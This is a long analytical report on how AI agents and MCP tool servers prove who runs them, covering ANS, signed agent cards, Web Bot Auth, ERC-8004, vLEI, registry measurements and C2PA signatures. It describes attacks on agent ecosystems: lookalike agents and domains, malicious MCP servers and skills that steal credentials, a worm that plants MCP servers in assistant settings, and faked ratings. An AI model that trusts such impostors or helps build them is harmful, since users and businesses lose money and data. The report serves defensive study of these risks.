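Courtney and colleagues provide two optional ways to identify the organisation behind an agent. In one, the agent's operator uses a server certificate with organisation or extended validation. An impostor would then need a registered company, but Ian Carroll showed how easy that is to get by registering one called "Stripe, Inc".

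The other option is to supply a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). These codes are public, so an impostor could copy the real firm's code into the field. The draft doesn't list checking the LEI as a condition for activating an agent, though the design document assigns the checking of such links to the monitoring service. Even a verified LEI helps only if the payment agent knows which LEI belongs to its supplier.

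ANS helps when a stranger buys an abandoned domain, a kind of lookalike that ordinary certificates handle badly. The authority rechecks domain control at each renewal and new version, and the monitoring service checks the domain's registration data for a new owner. If a different account registers an agent at a domain that already has an active one, the authority must revoke the older registration. A payment agent that checks the log could then see that the old supplier's agent is no longer valid. But the account check works only within one authority, and according to the design document, the old agent's reputation stays attached to the domain until somebody detects the change of owner.

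Sine describes a harder case, in which a supplier buys the company behind a purchasing agent and nudges the agent to recommend the supplier's products. Sine presents ANS as a way to detect this, but none of the three checks would necessarily reveal the sale if the same company still owns the domain and uses the same account.

### The designers' reply

The introduction to GoDaddy's code says that ANS "answers both questions" in the invoice story: whether the agent belongs to the supplier, and whether its code has changed. The design document is more careful. It says the impostor "starts cold" because its domain differs from the real supplier's, so it can't use the supplier's transaction history or reputation. But the document also says that domain control doesn't prove organisational identity, and that settling the $50,000 question takes other evidence.

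That evidence would come from other services. Auditors could vouch for an operator's security, and payment records could show how an agent has behaved. A separate service called a Trust Index would combine these with the log and score each agent on integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour and safety. The companion *TRUST INDEX SPEC* also defines three identity grades for operators, Basic, Verified and Premium, based on how thoroughly they have been vetted.

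A payment agent that refused to send $50,000 to any agent without a history would stop a new impostor, but it would also refuse a real supplier that had just set up its first agent. Most suppliers will be in that position in the early years of a new system. An impostor can also build a history. The design document's example of good behaviour is an agent that completed 14,000 small payments in a quarter, 99.7% of them successfully. Fraudsters could produce a similar record for an impostor agent by trading with other agents they control, unless the scoring service detected the scheme.

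Another gap arises when a platform hosts agents for many suppliers at addresses such as `supplier-invoicing.platform.example.com`, because the domain identifies only the platform. Under the design document, the supplier can sign a credential authorising the platform to act for it. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, avoids the problem by not accepting its own shared domains for registration, according to its *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS*.

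### Badges and the Linux Foundation

MuleSoft's catalogue shows a visual indicator beside verified agents in its search results. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* quotes GoDaddy as saying that every agent in its registry earns a badge to help users "quickly distinguish vetted agents from potentially malicious ones". But the registration steps in GoDaddy's developer guide are a request, a domain check, certificates and DNS records, and the domain check is automatic for domains bought from GoDaddy. Unless the company also screens agents in ways the guide doesn't mention, the impostor at `marlowpumps-billing.example` would earn the badge too.

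The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 23 June that it intended to take on ANS. It said ANS would let people verify who an agent represents. Cloudflare, Salesforce, Cisco and Infoblox were among the companies quoted in support.

On 10 November the Linux Foundation launched ANS as a project with eleven supporting organisations. A technical committee now governs the specification, which consists of seven documents that the project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes as drafts. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that runs a directory of agents, supports checks of ANS identities. The latest revision that Courtney and colleagues submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, dates from April 2026 and was due to expire on 15 October.

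The IETF has not chosen a scheme. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a special session on finding agents at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna had not yet led to a working group. Verisign, which runs .com, has proposed new types of DNS record for agents. Identity Digital has proposed a lasting identity that would record changes in a domain's ownership. Elliot Noss, the former head of the domain company Tucows, is working on a scheme called Groundmark, in which an identity service confirms who operates an agent and must disclose how it checked, so that the relying party can judge how reliable the confirmation is.

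All these companies have a commercial interest in domain names, as CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out. If agents need domains as identities, the industry will probably sell more of them, including some that firms buy only to keep them from impostors. That interest doesn't make the technical choice wrong, and a firm can give each agent a subdomain of a domain it already owns at no extra cost.

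### Signed agent cards and DNS-AID

An agent card is a file that lists an A2A agent's name, provider, abilities and address. Other agents usually find it at a standard location on the agent's domain. Since 2025 the protocol has allowed operators to sign their cards. The operator puts the card's text into a fixed order, so that trivial differences in layout don't affect the signature, and signs it with a private key. The signature comes with a label for the key and may include a web address for the public key.

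The signature shows that nobody has altered the card, which is useful if the client got it from a directory and not from the agent's own site. Its value as evidence about the operator depends on where the client got the public key. If the client gets the key from the web address in the card, an impostor can supply its own key there and the signature will pass. The provider's name is also just text in the card, so anyone with a key can sign a card that names Marlow Pumps as the provider.

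DNS-AID, drafted partly by engineers at the network company Infoblox, helps clients find agents. A company publishes records under its own domain that list its agents' locations and protocols. The newsletter Open Source Watch gives the example `chatbot.mcp._agents.example.com`. With DNSSEC, a client can check that the domain's owner published the record. The owner of `marlowpumps-billing.example` can publish and sign records in the same way.

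ANS adds certificates and a log, but with either ANS or DNS-AID, a client that has never dealt with the supplier still depends on somebody recognising a domain. Courtney and colleagues therefore give ANS a little too much credit when they say that clients learn where to connect from DNS-AID and whether to trust the agent from ANS.

### Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Web Bot Auth deals with the reverse situation, in which a website wants to know whose agent is visiting. Websites traditionally relied on a line of text in which each visiting program names itself, and anyone could type the name of Google's crawler there. In 2025 engineers at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, proposed that agents sign their requests instead:

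1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a directory on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the website's domain and has an expiry time.
3. The request names the domain that holds the directory.
4. The website fetches the public key from there and checks the signature.

OpenAI, for example, signs requests from its ChatGPT agent and names `chatgpt.com` in them. A fraudster can't produce that signature, but can register a domain such as `chatgpt-agents.example`, publish keys there and sign correctly. A website that admits only the domains on its own list would reject the fraudster's requests, but one that treats any valid signature as evidence of trustworthiness would accept them. Even with a list, an employee who adds domains by hand could mistake the fraudster's domain for OpenAI's.

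Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 for agents that shop on someone's behalf. It uses the same type of signature, but the merchant gets the public key from Visa's directory. Visa approves agents before it lists their keys, so a valid signature shows that Visa has accepted the agent. This gives the merchant a trustworthy introduction, in effect an edge name from Visa. Developers whom Visa hasn't approved can't take part.

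Visa's signature protects merchants from fake agents but doesn't help the shopper's agent check whether a shop is genuine. If a stranger buys the domain `marlowpumps-spares.example`, an approved agent that visits it will still sign its request correctly. The signature covers the shop's domain, so the stranger can't reuse it at another shop, but can still take an order and deliver nothing.

### ERC-8004 and the verifiable LEI

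ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, and its registry went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Each agent gets a numbered token that belongs to a blockchain account and points to a file with the agent's name, description, image and addresses. Only someone who controls the account's key can transfer the token or change where it points. Anyone who pays the network fee can register, and the name in the file is free text.

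A fraudster can't usefully imitate the token's number, because the registry assigns it and nobody recognises a company by a number. People will look at the name and image, which anyone can copy. The design document for ANS praises these tokens for their permanent reputation records, which remain even after a transfer. But a fraudster could buy a token with a good record and take over its reputation, as can happen with an abandoned domain.

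The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is the only scheme here that ties a key to a registered organisation and doesn't use a domain at all. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), the non-profit that oversees the codes, stands at the top of a chain:

1. GLEIF approves certain organisations as issuers and signs a credential for each one.
2. An issuer checks that the applicant represents a company that holds an LEI, and signs a credential that links the company's code to a long identifier derived from the company's own keys.
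3. The company can have further credentials issued to people who act for it, such as its finance director.
4. A relying party checks each signature up to GLEIF, and checks that nobody has revoked any of the credentials.

The company can replace its keys without losing the identifier, because it commits to its next key in advance. Someone who steals the current key therefore can't simply install a new one.

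The vLEI fixes the problem of copied LEIs. An impostor can type the Marlow Pumps code into a form, but can't sign as the holder of the matching credential. The impostor also can't pick a code that resembles the firm's, because LEI issuers assign the codes. Legal names remain a weak point, because both companies called Stripe could truthfully obtain a code and a credential.

| Scheme | What it ties the key to | Text a person sees | Who checks for resemblance |
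|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | A domain, and a versioned name at that domain | Display name, sometimes with a badge | Nobody in the draft |
| Signed A2A card | The card's contents | Name, provider and description in the card | Nobody |
| DNS-AID with DNSSEC | A domain | The agent's address | Nobody |
| Web Bot Auth | The domain that holds the key directory | Usually nothing, though site operators can see the domain | Nobody in the protocol; sites can keep their own lists |
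| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa approved | Whatever name the agent's provider displays | Nobody in the protocol; Visa could do it at approval |
| ERC-8004 | A numbered token, through its owner's account | Name and image in the registration file | Nobody |
| vLEI | A registered organisation's code | Legal name | Nobody; issuers check the organisation and its representatives |

### What a proof against impersonation assumes

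Cryptographers can prove that impersonation is practically impossible in systems like these, but the proof needs the verifier to have the right identifier already. A simplified version for domains runs as follows. Let *d* be the supplier's real domain, which the payment agent has on file. An impostor who controls neither *d* nor its private key tries to pass as *d*. The payment agent demands a certificate for *d* and a signature on a fresh random number. If the impostor passes, one of two things has happened:

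- The certificate contains the supplier's real public key, in which case the impostor has forged a signature.
- The certificate contains some other key, in which case a trusted authority has certified the wrong key for *d*.

No other case exists, so

P(accepts impostor as *d*) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(wrong certificate).

The chance of forging a modern signature is negligible. The chance of a wrong certificate is small, and the Silver and Gold checks reduce it further. When the identifier is a hash of a public key, an impostor would instead have to find another key with the same hash, which is as impractical as forging a signature. This strong guarantee covers every payment to a supplier whose identifier the company saved correctly.

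At first contact the payment agent doesn't yet have *d*. It has a supplier in mind and must work out the identifier from an invoice, a search result or a directory listing. If it picks the wrong identifier, the proof still holds for that identifier, and the payment agent gets a secure connection to the impostor. The bound therefore needs another term:

P(pays impostor) ≤ P(picks wrong identifier) + P(forged signature) + P(wrong certificate).

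If 2% of first invoices come from impostors and the payment agent accepts the domain on every one, it will pay impostors on 2% of first invoices, however strong the signatures are. Cryptography does not limit this risk, which depends on how the agent found the domain. Passkeys have the same limitation.

The formal properties Courtney and colleagues set out for ANS concern its log. They establish that an entry was in the log by a certain time, that nobody can later remove it undetected, and that the operator can't backdate it. All three would also hold for an impostor's entry.

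### Why the designers leave names to others

There are good reasons for ANS to stop at the domain. A program can check domain control in seconds at almost no cost, and anyone with a domain can pass without permission from a company such as Visa. An Infoblox executive quoted by the Linux Foundation praises ANS for having "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". The check also has a definite answer, whereas deciding whether one name is too close to another takes judgement.

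Courtney and colleagues also want a registration authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour. If a person spent five minutes on each, that would take 83 hours of work every hour. They therefore keep the minimum requirements low and encourage operators to supply more evidence in exchange for a better score. According to the project's website, "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

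Cost is a reason not to have people review every registration, but it doesn't rule out an automatic comparison. Many of those 1,000 registrations would be new versions of existing agents, whose domains need checking only once. Chrome already compares unfamiliar domains with popular ones while people browse. Affixes would be harder to judge, but a program could at least flag `marlowpumps-billing.example` for a closer look.

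Because anyone may run a registration authority, an impostor refused by one could go to another, and a small firm whose similar name is legitimate might have nowhere to appeal. Courtney and colleagues list name allocation and dispute resolution as subjects for a future paper.

Leaving names to another layer works only if some other layer handles them. The draft defines five roles (registration authorities, discovery services, log operators, Trust Index providers and the clients that verify agents), and none of them has to compare a new name with existing ones. Discovery services are the most natural place for this check because people and agents look there first for a supplier, but under the draft they only have to collect the registrations and make them searchable.

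## Agent and tool registries: what measurements of names have found

Directories of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to AI applications, listed tens of thousands of entries by mid-2025. Researchers have since published four large studies of tool and agent directories. They counted names that resemble each other, names that match a brand, and names whose owner or address had changed or could change. Names can resemble each other for honest reasons, so these studies don't show how many listings are impostors. That would require evidence that the publishers meant to deceive, and showing harm would require evidence that somebody lost something.

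### How a server gets listed

A listing gives a server's name, a description, its location and instructions for starting it. The code is usually hosted elsewhere. A local server is a package, for example on npm, that runs on the user's computer. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and is reached at a web address.

The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and was still a preview in late November 2026. It ties the first part of each name to a domain or to an account on GitHub, the site where most MCP developers keep their code. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol project's documentation, Marlow Pumps could get a name in two ways:

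1. Someone at the firm logs in through GitHub. The user `marlowpumps` may then publish under `io.github.marlowpumps/`. To publish under an organisation's account, the person must be one of its owners, because ordinary members could otherwise overwrite its servers.
2. The firm proves that it controls `marlowpumps.example`. It creates a key pair, puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs the login with the private key. It may then publish under `example.marlowpumps/`, which is the domain written backwards.

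The registry also checks that the publisher controls the package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* explains that a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) must carry a label with the listing's server name. Before version 1.7.9, the registry skipped this check if the image's host was refusing requests because it had received too many. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a publisher could use this to attach their own name to somebody else's image.

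These checks cover only the part of the name before the slash. The owner of `marlowpumps-billing.example` can publish under `example.marlowpumps-billing/`, and any GitHub user can publish a server called `marlow-pumps-official` under their own account. Reversing the domain does help against misleading subdomains, because someone using `marlowpumps.invoice-desk.example` would have to publish under `example.invoice-desk.marlowpumps/`, which puts the registered domain first.

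The Model Context Protocol maintainers write in their documentation that namespaces ensure servers "come from their claimed sources". That is true if the claimed source is an account or a domain, but not if it is the company a reader associates with the rest of the name.

When the registry opened, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited people to report servers "impersonating legitimate services", which maintainers could take down. But under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the only grounds for removal are illegal content, malware, spam and broken servers, and users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". A working server with a misleading name and no malware doesn't clearly fall under any of these grounds. The registry mainly supplies other directories, so when maintainers remove a server, each directory that copied the entry has to drop it separately.

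### Packages with the same base name

For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers in June and July 2025, before the official registry existed. The servers came from six sources: the directories mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, which mostly link to code on GitHub, and Smithery and npm, which host files themselves.

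Li and Gao's finding about names comes only from npm, which supplied fewer than 8,000 of the servers. Developers there usually mark an MCP server by adding something to a base name, as in `firecrawl-mcp` or `mcp-server-code-runner`, but nobody has standardised the additions. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such an affix. In 80.6% of the groups, or about 329, the packages had different maintainers.

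An affix squatter would produce this pattern, but so would two strangers who each built a server for the same service. One of Li and Gao's examples is `mcp-image-server`, whose base name, "image", belongs to nobody, so a second developer could publish `image-mcp` and create a group without imitating anyone. Li and Gao did not identify any of the 408 groups as impersonation. They ran their scanner for misleading tool descriptions and unsafe code on the four directories but not on the npm packages. The 408 groups therefore show that knowing a real server's name gives a user little help in choosing between packages, but not how many of the other packages are fraudulent.

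### Unverified servers with brand names

UpGuard (2026) published two measurements in April 2026. For the first, it collected 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from public GitHub repositories and read the names of the MCP servers in them. Many names were slight variants of others. Most of these variants differed only in capitalization, and a few contained misspellings, though UpGuard gave no count.

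The misspellings are weak evidence that users make the mistakes typosquatters need, though UpGuard treats them as proof. In these files, the server's name is usually a label, as in the settings Li and Gao reproduce, and separate lines give the package or web address that the application will use. Someone can therefore misspell the label and still run the right server. Tschacher's 2016 experiment with misnamed packages was more convincing because it recorded programs that people had run.

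UpGuard took 43 brand keywords, such as "GitHub" and "Tableau", from verified servers and searched for them among unverified servers in major registries. It found 3 to 15 unverified matches for each official server, and these matches made up 10–16% of all servers in the registries it studied. The two figures are hard to reconcile for MCP.so, the largest registry, which had over 17,000 servers. Ten per cent of those would be 1,700, or about 40 per keyword. Both figures could be right if MCP.so lists several official servers for one brand.

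UpGuard calls all the servers it found "lookalikes", but its method finds any server that mentions a brand. A hobbyist who connects an assistant to HubSpot, a sales and marketing platform, would probably put "HubSpot" in the name. UpGuard found nine remote HubSpot servers, one of them from HubSpot, and all nine were receiving traffic. It acknowledges that developers naturally share tools for platforms they like. It also sells a service that detects brand impersonation, so it benefits if companies see a high count of lookalikes as a threat.

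Connectors built in good faith can still put users at risk. The most used server for GitHub on Smithery was unofficial. Smithery hosted it but took the code from an individual's GitHub account, so a thief who got into that account could have reached everyone who used the server. Those users' safety depended more on the security of one person's password than on whether the server's name was misleading.

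### 163,500 agents under one domain

In July 2026 Lowe, in *The AI Agent Attack Surface Is Growing*, counted about 223,000 distinct agent names in public directories, about 174,000 of them from ANS. Lowe leads threat research at ZeroFox, which sells protection against brand impersonation. About 163,500 of the ANS agents (94%) had addresses under one domain, `helpagent.club`, and just over 5% had addresses under another, `agenthost.club`. Lowe thinks GoDaddy provides `helpagent.club` free to its customers.

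Each agent on this shared platform gets its own long address, such as `support-` followed by a random code, but the domain check in ANS can't tell a plumber's genuine assistant from one impersonating a bank. A relying party can't block the domain without blocking all 163,500 agents. One advantage of having so many agents on one platform is that its operator could remove an impostor quickly.

The number of ANS agents rose from about 95,000 to 150,000 in three weeks of June. With 94% of the agents on one platform, most of that growth probably came from customers switching on a free product, not from companies individually deciding to give their agents a verifiable identity.

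Some of these agents used the names of Zelle, Cash App, U.S. Bank, Citibank, the US Postal Service and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The one with the IRS's name was on a free hosting domain, so it is safe to assume the IRS doesn't run it. One agent presented itself as Zelle customer support and offered to look up orders and resolve account problems, but its display name was somebody's iCloud email address. This is close to proof of deceit, though other entries could be tests or jokes.

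Lowe gives no total for the impostors, so their share of the 174,000 can't be calculated, and he reports no victims. He argues that the danger grows once agents can pay each other without a person looking, because a person would notice the iCloud address. That is a reasonable worry about the future, but the count covered only registrations.

### Old names with new owners or new addresses

Li and Gao also looked for abandoned names, the kind of lookalike that careful reading can't catch. They found two routes by which a stranger could take over an existing listing:

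- A developer deletes their GitHub account. After 90 days GitHub lets anyone register the old name. A stranger could take it and recreate the missing server, and the directory would still link to it. Li and Gao found 212 such listings.
- A developer renames their account. GitHub redirects old links to the new name until somebody claims the old one and recreates the project there, at which point the links lead to the stranger's version. They found 304 of these. In 139 cases the developer had also submitted the server again under the new name, so a user would see both.

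That makes 516 listings, about 1% of the 52,539 in the four directories. Li and Gao checked that the account names were free but didn't claim any, and they don't report that anyone else had.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often registry listings change while their names stay the same. Kraishan downloaded the whole official MCP registry in August 2026, when it contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Only 35.9% of version records list a remote address. If the same proportion of the 8,900 servers had one, roughly 12% of those that could have changed hosts did.

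Kraishan writes that most of the moves "are surely routine migrations", such as a developer changing hosting companies. But neither the registry nor the user's software can tell a migration from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server. If Marlow Pumps moved its parts server to a new host, and a thief later moved it to another, customers would see the same name throughout.

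Other changes were far more common. About half of the 8,900 servers had changed their description, package or address between versions. Typically, these servers made their first change on the day they appeared, probably because developers were correcting a first upload. The registry doesn't record what a server's tools do, so a publisher could also change a tool's behaviour without the change appearing there.

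Two more reports describe listings that point to domains their publishers lost or never owned. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) covers a survey of 15,465 public MCP servers in which the security company OX found expired domains and no sign that marketplaces had vetted the entries. A stranger could buy an expired domain and answer in the old server's place. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an attack of this kind already under way. Skills are sets of instructions that agents load to perform a task, and some skill writers had used made-up domains as examples. Those domains now led some visitors to scams. The security company Manifold found them in 349 skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub. Using the reserved ending .example would have avoided this.

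### Confirmed impostors

Outside the four counts, security researchers have caught several impostors whose software did something hidden, which shows they were deceptive. Four reports describe the main cases. PolicyLayer's *Typosquatting MCP Servers* covers a fake server for Postmark, a service that sends email. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* covers a campaign on ClawHub, the main marketplace for skills used by the OpenClaw agent. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a copy of a server for Oura health-tracking rings. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Apiiro on fake tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges.

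| Case | Where users found it | What it secretly did | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 | npm | Copied every email to the attacker | 1,643 downloads; number of real users unknown |
| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | ClawHub | Stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallet data | At least 1,184 malicious skills; no count of victims |
| Copy of the Oura server, February 2026 | GitHub and MCP Market | Installed a program that steals passwords | No count of victims |
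| Fake Lighter and Aster servers, November 2026 | GitHub | Installed a password stealer and a clipboard hijacker | About $49,900 in the attackers' wallets |

On ClawHub, the attackers gave skills names like those of popular ones, then inflated their download counts and ratings to rank them higher. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) traces the 1,184 malicious skills, not all of which had lookalike names, to twelve accounts, one of which published 677. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish, and the marketplace didn't tie accounts to a verified identity. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed this campaign, though the attackers could have opened more accounts.

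In *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, Underhill (June 2026) reported that people were also registering ClawHub publisher names that users would associate with somebody else. Squatting on npm similarly moved from package names to scopes.

The Oura case is the clearest example of a lookalike in an MCP registry. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI engineer, wrote the real server, `oura-mcp-server`. The attackers copied the code into a project called `MCP-oura`, added malware to the download and submitted it to MCP Market. According to Straiker, they also used several other GitHub accounts to make the project look popular. Straiker calls the missing credit to Korbak "the smoking gun", but the malware is much better evidence, because careless developers also copy projects without credit.

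An "official" badge wouldn't have helped anyone choose between the two servers, because the genuine one was also a community project. Most of the unverified servers UpGuard counted are presumably community projects too. A user looking for Korbak's server needed to know Korbak's account name, which they couldn't learn by searching for "Oura".

Of the four cases, only the fake exchange tools have a sum of money attached. Their stated purpose was to let an assistant check a customer's reward points at Lighter or Aster. The malware ran as soon as the assistant started the server, so approving each tool call did not protect the user, as The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also notes. A clipboard hijacker replaces a copied wallet address with the thief's. The same operation had 36 live repositories, and its wallets had been receiving money since February,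 so some victims may never have installed an MCP server.

PolicyLayer also includes SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that the security company Socket disclosed in February 2026. The attack was ordinary typosquatting with a new way of stealing data. The worm spread through at least 19 software packages with misspelled names, such as `suport-color`. After a victim installed one, it added a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other applications.

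All of these cases come from npm, GitHub or directories that nearly anyone can join. None comes from the app directories that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run inside their own assistants, possibly because those companies review apps before listing them. But fakes got past Apple's reviewers for years, and outsiders mostly learned of them one at a time, so the lack of known cases in these newer, smaller directories is weak evidence that they contain no fakes.

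### Open and curated registries

UpGuard compared the sizes of four registries in April 2026:

| Registry | Servers | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP Registry | 57 | Established providers only |
| Official MCP registry | About 1,000 | Anyone with a GitHub account or a domain |
| Smithery | Over 3,500 | Anyone; 8% of a sample of 847 had an "official" badge |
| MCP.so | Over 17,000 | Anyone; unclear criteria for its "official" label |

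Lowe counted nearly 16,000 entries in the official registry in July, and Kraishan counted 21,643 in August. UpGuard's figure is far lower, so either the registry grew about twentyfold in four months or UpGuard counted something narrower.

MCP.so had about 300 times as many servers as GitHub's list. If UpGuard's 10–16% applies to MCP.so, between 1,700 and 2,700 of its servers used one of the 43 brand names without being verified. On GitHub's list, a user searching for one of those brands would find the official server or nothing. To be listed there, an attacker would have to get past GitHub's selection, which is much harder than filling in a form.

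But GitHub's list is safe mainly because it leaves almost everything out. Korbak's server would not qualify, and neither would most small firms' first attempts. People who want those tools will look in the larger directories, or on GitHub itself, where the fake exchange servers were, so a curated list mainly protects the customers of well-known companies.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, ties each server it builds for its catalogue to one exact version of the source code and sorts publishers into trust levels (Docker, 2025). Fixing the version also helps with the changes that Kraishan measured, since a publisher can't replace the code under a name unless Docker makes a new release. However, the behaviour of a remote service that the code connects to can still change.

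### Registrations and ratings under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard under which anyone can register an agent, also has a reputation registry where anyone can rate one. Ratings could help a customer who can't tell two agents apart by name.

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with data up to 1 September 2026, found 530,266 agent registrations from 321,100 blockchain addresses on 16 networks. On BNB Chain, the largest network with 324,450 registrations, nearly every address had registered just one agent. Shen and colleagues think this looks like people creating many accounts to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered about 33 agents each. Limiting registrations per address would stop this kind of bulk registration, but not people creating many accounts. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the total above 550,000 by October.

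Many of these identities may have no working agent behind them. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports that BNB Chain had 62% of all identities but 2% of the ratings, and that only 1.48% of its identities published an MCP service. An agent could offer another kind of service, so the 1.48% is only a rough sign of activity.

A small group of addresses produces most of the ratings. Shen and colleagues found 505,567 of them from 21,872 addresses, and on the Gnosis network a single address had written every one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looked more closely at three networks. On BNB Chain it found 76 reviewers who had submitted an average of 387 ratings each. Zhang and colleagues summarise its test for coordination, which flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source:

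| Network | Ratings | Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing them | Cost of submitting one top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Chain | 29,444 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

The coordination test could wrongly flag two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange, because they would share a source unless the analysis set exchanges aside. The number of ratings also varies between studies. *The Web4 Agent Economy* counted only 11,705 on BNB Chain, presumably because it covered a different period. Two other results don't depend on the coordination test. More than 98% of ratings came with neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can't check that the reviewer ever used the agent. Most agents also have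 very few ratings, so a single top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a score of 90.

None of these studies compared the names of ERC-8004 agents with known brands, so nobody knows how many of the agents are impostors. For less than a cent, a fraudster could register an agent named "Marlow Pumps Invoicing" on Base and give it a top rating from a second account. The real firm's new agent would start with no ratings.

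## Signed AI outputs: who the signature names

People often see a picture somewhere other than the website that first published it, so they have no domain to check. Content Credentials address this by storing signed metadata about a file's origin in the file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta, writes the standard. A reader who sees the signer's name still has to work out whose name it is, and whether that party made the picture, published it or only supplied the software.

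### From the file to the name on screen

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification defines the parts. An AI image generator would sign a picture like this:

1. The software writes statements about the picture, called assertions. One might be that an AI model generated it.
2. It computes a hash of the file and adds that as another assertion. The hash leaves out the space where the credentials themselves will go.
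3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in one record, the claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim, the signature and the signing certificate into a manifest, and embeds the manifest in the file.

A validator, the program that checks the file, then recomputes the hashes, tests the signature with the public key in the certificate, and tries to trace the certificate to an authority on a trust list.

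If somebody changes a pixel, the hashes no longer match. But anyone can strip out the manifest, which leaves an ordinary unsigned picture. A watermark hidden in the pixels can carry a number that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* says the company now also adds Google's SynthID watermark to its images.

Only the trust list gives evidence of who the signer is. An impostor can write assertions, hash a file and sign it with a home-made certificate, and every hash and signature will be correct. Under C2PA's rules, the validator must report that signing credential as untrusted. According to C2PA, Content Credentials show whether somebody has tampered with the information in them and whether the signer is on a known trust list, but not whether the information is "true".

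C2PA's main list holds certificate authorities. Since the start of 2026, they have supplied the certificates for products that C2PA has accepted as conforming. Before that, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to join an interim list. The simplest and cheapest option was usually an email-signing certificate. Validators may still accept the interim list, but C2PA expects their displays to distinguish it from the main one.

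Under the new rules, DigiCert's *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates* requires the organisation's name to match its government registration exactly, and to match its entry on C2PA's list of conforming products. If the applicant enters a different name, DigiCert overwrites it. These rules prevent invented names. The registration check alone would not have stopped the second "Stripe, Inc", which was also registered with a government, but that company would also have needed a product that passed C2PA's conformance programme.

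### Company, model, publisher or person

| Who signs | Name in the certificate | Other names that may appear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for images from ChatGPT and its programming interface | The company | The model and the service that produced the image |
| Google, for photos from the Pixel 10's camera app | The company | The device or app |
| Makers of cameras with Content Credentials, such as Leica and Canon | Normally the camera maker | The photographer, if someone adds the name |
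| News publishers on a separate list | The publisher | The journalist, if the publisher adds the name |

OpenAI became a conforming product in May 2026, and PhotoWorkout, a photography site, reports that OpenAI's manifests identify the model. Lynch and Hanna (2025) write in Google's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10 signs every photo its camera app takes.

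The person who typed the prompt or pressed the shutter normally isn't named, and C2PA doesn't require anyone to identify them. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* gives people and organisations a separate option of signing selected assertions with their own credentials, in addition to the software's signature.

A fraudster could ask ChatGPT for a picture of a Marlow Pumps warehouse, and the file would carry OpenAI's genuine signature. The signature would correctly identify the company whose model made the picture, but it would not show whether Marlow Pumps was involved.

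### A newsroom and its impostor

News publishers wanted their own names on their pictures rather than a camera maker's, so the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, started a list of verified publishers in September 2024. The list includes the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Agence France-Presse. IPTC says the certificates protect established news organisations from "imposters" and imply no judgement of their editorial position.

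Take an invented newspaper, the Marlow Herald, owned by Marlow Herald Ltd. To join the list under IPTC's November 2026 policy, it needs:

- a credential from IPTC, which checks the publisher
- a certificate from an approved authority, which checks that the organisation is registered and that the applicant acts for it
- the same organisation details in both
- a "common name", one of the name fields in a certificate, that no other organisation on the list uses.

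An impostor sets up a real company called Marlow Herald News Ltd. Both parties sign pictures, and all the hashes and signatures are correct. The results depend on which lists the validator uses:

| Signer and certificate | C2PA's list only | C2PA's and IPTC's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, with its IPTC-listed certificate | Untrusted | Trusted: Marlow Herald |
| Impostor, with a home-made certificate that copies the name | Untrusted | Untrusted |
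| Impostor, with a genuine certificate in its own name, not listed | Untrusted | Untrusted |
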